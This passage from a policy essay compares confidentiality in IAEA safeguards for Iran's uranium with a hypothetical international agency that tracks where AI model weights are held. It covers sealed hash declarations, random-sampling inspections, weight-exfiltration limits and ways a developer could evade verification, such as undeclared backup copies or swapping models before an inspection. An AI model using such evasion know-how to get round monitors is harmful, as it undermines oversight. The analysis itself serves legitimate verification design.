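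The simplest arrangement is to limit who can read Iran's account. Iran could show it to a few inspectors it had accepted, who would read it in Tehran and leave the document there. The agency would then tell the Board how much of the June 2025 stock it had accounted for, without saying which parts were intact or buried, or where they were. That would be enough for the Board to judge the risk of diversion, but the Board would have to relax its request for locations.

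A sealed declaration could commit Iran to an account of its nuclear material before it was safe to reveal. Iran would list every cylinder, its contents and its location, add a long random number, and run the text through a hash function, a standard cryptographic tool that turns text into a short code. It would send only the code to the IAEA. Nobody could work out the locations from the code, but if Iran changed even one digit of the list before disclosing it, the list would no longer match the code.

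This would prove when Iran wrote its account but not that the account was true. It would stop Iran from moving two cylinders in March and later claiming that they had been under rubble since the previous June. Iran would still have to submit the report that its agreement requires, because the code would not count as one. The IAEA could accept the code only as a temporary measure, with a fixed date for opening the list.

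The third device is to count the uranium away from its store. Suppose Iran lists 16 cylinders as intact and within reach. Inspectors choose some of the numbers at random, and Iran has two days to bring those cylinders to an agreed building. The inspectors measure and seal them, and Iran takes them away again. If Iran has diverted two of the 16 and inspectors ask for four, the chance that they miss both is:

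(14/16) × (13/15) × (12/14) × (11/13) = 55%

They would therefore have a 45% chance of catching the diversion. Making a new random draw every month would raise that chance.

| Cylinders chosen each month | Chance of detection in one month | In three months |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 24% | 56% |
| 4 | 45% | 83% |
| 8 | 77% | 99% |
| 16 | 100% | 100% |

Only a full count would reliably meet the one-month goal. Smaller samples would still be much better than no inspections, and would put less uranium on the road at once. The method fails if Iran can explain a missing cylinder by saying it is buried, so the sealed list would have to separate the buried cylinders from the others before the first draw. Inspectors would eventually have to dig for the buried ones.

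Other governments would worry about the precedent, because any state could claim to fear an attack and ask to keep its uranium at a secret location. The IAEA could limit the arrangement to states that have recently suffered an attack on a safeguarded plant, and end it if the state missed a count. A satellite or a paid informant could also follow the lorry back to the store on any trip, so the arrangement would work only if the United States and Israel left the lorries alone.

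## What an AI agency would inherit if it held the locations of model weights

Several proposals for controlling advanced artificial intelligence (AI) are based on the IAEA, and under some of them an international body would know where companies keep their AI models. A model consists of its weights, the billions or trillions of numbers that a developer sets by training it on data, so anyone who copies the weights has the model. No international agency holds a list of weight locations today, so the best guides to what could go wrong are the proposals and the IAEA's experience.

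### Proposals that would create such a list

Some possible rules on AI would restrict how a finished model is used, such as a ban on designing weapons with it. To check compliance, a verifier has to know about every running copy. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, compared several ways to do this and thought the most promising was to keep a model's weights at a few monitored locations. Security there would have to stop the developer's own staff and the host government, as well as outsiders, from taking a copy. They estimated that developing this would take one to five years.

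Scher and Thiergart also considered encrypting the weights so that only certain chips could decrypt them, and running one small but essential part of every computation in a monitored data centre. With either method, an agency could tell where a model was in use without needing a list of files. But the chips may not be secure enough for the decryption, and the split computation is speculative. Part of their advice on confidentiality is to build AI data centres apart from other computers and from sensitive military sites, so that inspectors don't come across unrelated secrets.

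Developers may gather their weights in a few places for their own security. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) would confine weights to "weight enclaves", isolated networks each in a single physical facility. A developer could have several enclaves but could not connect them directly, and would have to move large amounts of data between them on encrypted physical media. An agency could then ask for a list of enclaves instead of searching for files.

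Special hardware could serve some of the same purposes. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes a "logical wall" around a group of verified devices, which would prevent anyone from moving a model outside the group for forbidden uses. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) suggests that hardware custody of weights could support multilateral verification, though it does not present this as a complete solution.

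The most detailed treaty text comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that wants governments to halt the development of AI much more capable than people. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a coalition led by the United States and China, with a technical body to run inspections. They acknowledge that the political will for it does not exist.

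The draft would register chips rather than weights. Any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared facility. Governments would have 120 days to submit a register of the chips' location, type, quantity and serial numbers, and would update it at least every 90 days. Offering a leading model to the public takes far more than 16 chips, so the register would cover nearly every place where such models are used at large scale.

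For medium-sized training runs, the draft would also require the government to give the technical body copies of the model on request, including the finished version. The agency would then hold some of the weights as well as their locations. The IAEA, by contrast, takes small samples of uranium for analysis but does not require states to hand over their stockpiles.

The draft's confidentiality clause, which resembles paragraph 5 of INFCIRC/153, requires the technical body to take precautions to protect commercial, industrial, security and state secrets. But the body must also give the United States and China everything it receives, and it "does not filter or withhold information" from them. Scher and colleagues accept that verification risks leaking secrets and think the agreement is worth that risk.

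Other proposals would disclose less. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent ways to check rules on large-scale AI, and recommends automated tests that can report as little as a yes or no. It does not specify which organisation should run the tests. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes an International AI Agency that would monitor national regulators. Auditors could check a data centre by sending challenges to random chips, which would show whether a chip was busy but not what it was computing.

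*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) proposes recording a cryptographic fingerprint of all the data entering or leaving a data centre. An auditor could later demand some of the underlying data, which would go to a separate facility for confidential checks. An agency using this method would have to know where the data centre is, but not necessarily which models are inside.

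### Site, room and machine

"Location" can mean the address of a data centre, the room or enclave that contains the weights, or the servers and storage devices that hold them. Different checks need different levels of detail.

| Level | What the agency would know | Checks that need it |
|---|---|---|
| Site | The address of the data centre | Counting declared sites; sending inspectors; comparing satellite images |
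| Room | The hall or enclave, and its connections to the outside | Placing seals and cameras; looking for undeclared connections |
| Machine | The servers and storage devices that hold a given model | Confirming which model is running; counting copies |

The serial numbers in Scher and colleagues' draft identify individual machines but do not show which model a machine is running. An agency could therefore have a complete register of chips and still not know where any particular model was.

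Some location checks don't require an address. Scher and Thiergart describe chips whose approximate location could be verified by measuring how quickly they respond to servers around the world. This might reveal only the region, but someone who extracted a chip's secret key could fake its location.

An inspector has to check the individual machine to confirm which model it is running. *AI Integrity* (2026) recommends periodically comparing a model in service with a reference fingerprint. This works poorly during training because the weights keep changing, so there is no stable fingerprint to use. Machine-level records go out of date fastest, since operators can move work between servers at any time.

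An agency could keep permanent records only of sites, leave room plans at the data centre, and look at individual machines only during a visit. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes physical inspections as already feasible, but labour-intensive and unable to provide continuous monitoring. Between visits the agency would have to rely on seals, cameras and recording devices.

The site is usually the least sensitive of the three. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably find data centres with as few as 10,000 H100-equivalent chips. A foreign government would learn more from knowing which hall contains a particular company's best model.

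### Where the comparison with uranium fails

A thief who takes uranium leaves less of it behind, while a thief who copies weights leaves the original untouched. The IAEA's accounting formula shows the difference. A company starts the year with three declared copies of a model, makes two more and deletes one, so its books show four. Inspectors find four:

copies unaccounted for = (3 + 2 − 1) − 4 = 0

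The result is still zero if a thief has a fifth copy. Measuring more accurately would not help, because nothing is missing.

The nearest substitute is to limit how much data can leave. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte. If an enclave could send out only one megabit per second, a full copy would take about 93 days to send, so a monthly check of outgoing traffic could reveal a leak before it was complete. The *SL5 Standard* includes an outbound limit of this kind, though the rate here is invented. Such a limit would not stop somebody from carrying a storage device out of the building.

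Model weights can also be stolen remotely. Physical protection of nuclear material assumes that an intruder has to reach the material, which gives guards time to respond. Against a remote thief, the building's address and the number of guards matter much less than the security of its computers. If an agency collected only street addresses, its records would be of little use to such a thief, but descriptions of an enclave's outside connections would be as sensitive as the floor plan of a uranium store.

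Copies are also numerous and move quickly. Over an ordinary 10-gigabit link between its own data centres, a company could send the one-terabyte model in about 13 minutes. Scher and colleagues would require 14 days' notice before anyone moved AI chips, which is practical for equipment that travels by lorry. The same notice for weights would stop a company from shifting work to another data centre after a power cut. An agency could instead approve sites in advance and let the company move copies among them, but it would then know only where a model might be.

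Most holders of model weights are companies, while the parties to a treaty would be states. Belfield expected international rules to concentrate on five to ten of the largest companies. The IAEA also inspects private plants, but a uranium store is in only one country, whereas a model can involve several. If an American company runs its model on rented machines in Norway, then Norway, the United States and the owner of the machines could each have a duty to report it, or each could assume that another had done so. Scher and colleagues make each government responsible for the chip clusters in its jurisdiction, which settles who must report chips but not who must report an encrypted backup of the weights on a storage device.

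There is no point in listing the locations of "open-weight" models, because their developers publish the weights for anyone to download. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, reports that Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, had more than two million public models in 2025. He argues for an institution like the IAEA that would rely on safeguards in the hardware, because restricting access could push the use of models to places that nobody supervises.

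*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) argues that the central difference is what inspectors can measure. IAEA safeguards rest on physical quantities, but AI capabilities have no equivalent. A list of locations avoids part of this problem because inspectors can count chips and visit rooms. Fingerprints of weights are even more exact than measurements of uranium, since two files either match or do not. But changing one number in a trillion produces a different fingerprint, so a developer can easily make a nearly identical copy that does not match.

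Secrecy about weights may also matter for less time if AI progress continues, because a file's location loses much of its value once rivals have a model as good. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that the nearest Chinese company was about six months behind the leading American ones. Under the treaty they propose, however, nobody could legally train a better model, so the best existing weights could stay valuable for decades. The agency would have to protect their locations for as long.

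### Applying the IAEA's rules to weights

A rule that an agency may ask only for the information it needs would often rule out a list of where model weights are held. To check a limit on the size of training runs, the agency needs to know where the chips are and how people used them. Baker and colleagues prefer to account for computing power because AI chips, unlike data or algorithms, are relatively specialised and take up a lot of space. Only rules about the use of finished models clearly require the agency to know where the copies are.

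The minimum would be harder to define for AI than for uranium. The IAEA can use a standard questionnaire because nuclear plants change slowly. AI methods change within months, so Scher and colleagues let the head of the technical body alter some thresholds immediately, for up to 30 days. A government might therefore have to declare more than it expected when it signed. Their draft also requires "all training code" and "all training data" for monitored runs, which is hard to describe as a minimum, and developers would surely object. Intelligence services would probably object to a much narrower requirement, because inspectors who asked for the minimum in Iraq missed the undeclared work in neighbouring buildings.

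Examining sensitive information on the owner's premises is even more important for weights than for drawings. If a company got a storage device back after 12 days, as Iran did with the missing Fordow pages, it could not tell whether somebody had copied the contents. Scher and colleagues' draft forbids inspectors to remove storage devices or data from a training facility, but its requirement to supply copies of the model on request removes much of that protection. The draft allows the technical body to test models either at its own facilities or at monitored data centres. Using only the monitored data centres would remove one reason to send that body the weights.

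The verifying government would object that the host could show inspectors a different model from the one it normally runs. Scher and Thiergart propose using a protected section of a chip to fingerprint the weights and code during the test, for comparison with a fingerprint from ordinary use. They thought this was close to ready but were unsure whether existing chips could withstand tampering by a determined government.

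Managed access would need more new technology. In a workshop, an inspector can hold a radiation detector against a covered machine, but machines in a data centre look much the same whatever they are computing, so the inspector depends almost entirely on a measuring device. The host worries that the device will copy secrets, and the inspector worries that the host has rigged it. Cankaya and colleagues try to avoid both problems by using passive parts to split the light in the optical cables, so that neither side has to trust a processor the other supplied. They estimate that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration device in a few months.

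Military data centres would cause the fiercest arguments. Scher and colleagues would allow more automated checks and fewer foreign visitors at sensitive sites. The American national security exclusion does little harm to nuclear safeguards, but an AI agreement between the United States and China would exist mainly to restrain those two countries. If both excluded their military data centres completely, the agency could not give either country the assurance it wanted.

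The need-to-know rule carries over easily to the agency's own staff. The IAEA gives its Board specific information only to the extent necessary, but Scher and colleagues' technical body would pass all its records to the American and Chinese governments, which both have very capable intelligence services. China's government is among the thieves an American developer most needs to keep out, and Chinese developers could say the same about the United States. Third countries would also have to let both governments see their registers without receiving the same access in return.

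The argument for sharing everything with both governments is serious, because neither Washington nor Beijing would stake its security on a conclusion it could not check. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted a similar exchange in the 1991 START treaty, which had a classified agreement on the coordinates and site diagrams of their strategic arms. But model weights, unlike missiles, can be stolen by copying, and exchanging site addresses would do much less damage than exchanging room plans. The agency could give both governments the addresses and keep the finer details for inspectors.

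The IAEA's rule on publication requires the consent of the state concerned before even a summary is published. An AI agency would have to decide whether to require the company's consent too, since the company would bear most of the loss. Scher and colleagues' draft requires no consent if the head of the technical body thinks publishing details may be necessary to reduce the risk of human extinction. They note that the IAEA's confidentiality rules have not stopped it from publishing regular, detailed reports. They mean this as reassurance, but Iran has complained about those reports for two decades. National totals would be safe to publish only if they combined figures from several holders, as with uranium.

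The procedures for handling breaches of confidentiality need the most revision. Scher and colleagues' article on disputes sets out steps for complaints by one government against another, but no separate procedure for a leak from the technical body. They write that IAEA staff face criminal penalties for leaks, but this overstates the precedent because immunity can prevent prosecution. The chemical weapons organisation's distinction between an actual disclosure and a mistake that creates a clear risk of one would be more useful. Because copying a file leaves the original in place, an investigator can more easily prove that someone left the file unprotected than that someone else read it.

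Compensation for leaks would be another point of dispute. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a closed model costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop. Developers would want the agency to be liable for that amount if it leaked their weights, and the governments that fund the agency would have good reason to refuse.

### Dangers that come with the list

As with the IAEA's inventories, a thief with the whole register could compare sites and look for the enclave with the best model and the weakest protection. The same *International AI Safety Report* says that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most sophisticated attackers, so helping them choose a target could matter a great deal. An agency that also stored copies of the models would itself be an attractive target.

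The list could also guide a military attack. Iran says it fears that its enemies will use information it gives the IAEA to choose targets. That would be a misuse of safeguards, but under Scher and colleagues' draft, using the register this way could be lawful. The draft permits governments, as a last resort, to sabotage or destroy AI hardware to stop someone from developing superintelligence, meaning AI capable of destroying humanity. Scher and colleagues argue that gathering the chips in declared facilities would make them easier to disable if necessary, which would deter cheating. Baker and colleagues also mention that known locations could inform enforcement.

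Declaring where model weights are held is riskier than making honest declarations under nuclear safeguards. A threat to bomb declared data centres, even if meant to enforce declarations, gives governments a reason to keep one copy of their best weights undeclared. Unlike uranium, a terabyte of weights can be copied in minutes and stored in a drawer. If a government had such a backup, bombing its declared sites would destroy the expensive chips but leave the model intact.

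Moving weights under threat would also leave fewer traces than moving uranium. If Iran took cylinders out of a tunnel, inspectors could eventually discover that they were gone. But a company could send a copy of its weights to a secret site and leave the declared copy running, and inspectors would find nothing missing. Scher and colleagues provide for emergency transfers of chips, which governments must report "as soon as practicable" so that the technical body can verify them. A similar rule for weights would need a fixed deadline, since Iran promised to report "at the earliest possible time" and did not. It would also have to cover both copies and moves, and set a date for deleting the extra copies.

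Accusations against the agency would be even harder to settle than Iran's accusations against the IAEA. The *International AI Safety Report* found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. That could mean nobody had stolen any, or that victims had not noticed or had kept quiet. If a foreign company released a model suspiciously similar to another developer's, the cause might be theft, training on the other model's answers, or independent work. Even proof of theft would not show whether the thief had learned the location from the agency, the developer, the data centre's owner or a government that had received the register.

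### Sealed declarations

The sealed declaration suggested above for Iran's cylinders could also work for data centres. The agency would hold only a fingerprint of each site's entry, made with a hash function, until the government opened that entry for checking, so it could not leak entries that were still sealed.

The random number added to each entry, known as a salt, is necessary because locations are easy to guess. A country has a limited number of data centres, so without salts a computer could calculate the fingerprint of every possible address and look for a match. A different long salt in each entry makes guessing infeasible and ensures that opening one entry reveals nothing about the others.

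Nuclear researchers worked out this idea in detail before anyone applied it to AI. Glaser and Philippe proposed it for warhead stockpiles in *Cryptographic Escrow of Nuclear Warhead Inventories for Early Commitment and Non-intrusive Verification* (2017). Philippe, Glaser and Felten then designed a version for North Korea in *A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification* (2019). The United States wanted North Korea to declare all its nuclear sites at the start of negotiations, but North Korea could reasonably regard such a declaration as a list of targets.

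Their scheme lays a grid over the country, with points one minute of latitude and longitude apart:

7 × 6 × 60² = 151,200 points

Each point gets its own sealed entry, which either describes a site or records that there is none. A computer combines the entries' fingerprints in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, until only one remains. North Korea would publish only this top fingerprint, which would fit on a piece of paper. To open one entry, it would supply the text and the 18 other fingerprints needed to recalculate the top one. Philippe and colleagues expected only 100 to 200 of the points to contain sites.

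The scheme has other features that suit weights. Each entry includes a random number from the inspecting side, which proves that the government wrote the entry after receiving the number. Entries can have layers, so that North Korea could reveal a site's address first and its inventory later. For an AI agency, the layers could be the site, the room and the machine. The government could also sign a new set of fingerprints at regular intervals and link each set to the one before, so that it could not change earlier entries unnoticed.

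More recent work develops parts of the same idea. Perry and Zhukov (2025), in *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads*, add a way to prove that a declaration respects a treaty's limits without revealing its contents. The *Demonstrative Verification Report* (2025) from UNIDIR, the United Nations' disarmament research institute, describes a state that seals a declaration of its missile silos, uses public random numbers to select some, and shows under satellite observation that they are empty. Cankaya and colleagues' method is the closest AI counterpart, although it seals records of data traffic rather than a list of places.

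A hypothetical country has 12 declared enclaves and seals an entry for each. One entry is false because it names an approved model, while the machines actually run a modified one. Inspectors open three entries at random and visit those sites. Their chance of picking the false one is 3 in 12, or 25%. If the country seals a new list every quarter, still with one false entry, and inspectors draw three from all 12 each time, their chance of finding a false entry within a year is:

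1 − (0.75)⁴ ≈ 68%

This calculation assumes that the draws are independent and that a visit to the right site always reveals the falsehood. More rounds improve the odds of detecting it, but they also disclose more of the secret information.

| Rounds | Chance of finding the false entry | Average number of the 12 sites revealed so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 3.0 |
| 2 | 44% | 5.3 |
| 4 | 68% | 8.2 |
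| 8 | 90% | 10.8 |

The two columns rise together because inspectors can check only what the government opens. After four rounds, any honest site also has a 68% chance of having been opened. Sealing therefore delays disclosure and limits how much the agency holds at any time, but thorough checking eventually reveals most of the list. This matters less if the country moves its enclaves every few years, or if the inspectors who read an opened entry leave it at the site.

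Weights also create a problem that North Korean missiles would not. Scher and colleagues would give a government 24 hours to admit inspectors for a challenge inspection. A cheating developer could use that time to replace the modified model with the declared one, making the false entry true before inspectors arrived. A record of incoming traffic would show a large transfer, unless the developer already had the declared model inside the building. Inspectors would need a fingerprint of the running model from before the draw, which again requires trustworthy devices on the machines.

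If thieves attacked a site whose entry was still sealed, the agency could defend itself against accusations by showing that it had never received the address. The government and the data centre's staff would remain possible sources of the leak. The United States and China might still refuse such an arrangement, because their own analysts couldn't study entries until they were opened. A government could also refuse to open an entry when its turn came, and the fingerprint would then prove only that the government had written something.

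The most important limit of sealing is that it does not reveal undeclared sites. If the country left a thirteenth enclave off the list, opening all 12 entries would not reveal it. Philippe and colleagues rely on challenge inspections to find such sites. If the United States suspected a location, it would give North Korea the coordinates, and North Korea would have to prove whether its declaration included a site there. If it did not, inspectors would visit. Such questions would need a limit, because a government that could ask about every point on the grid would soon learn every declared location.

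A challenge also requires suspicion about a particular place. The size and electricity demand of a large hidden data centre give grounds for suspicion. A backup copy that nobody runs draws no power, and Baker and colleagues warn that even small-scale use of a model could hide within the margin of error of power measurements. They also warn that whistleblowers are unlikely to expose such use reliably, because so few people need to be involved.
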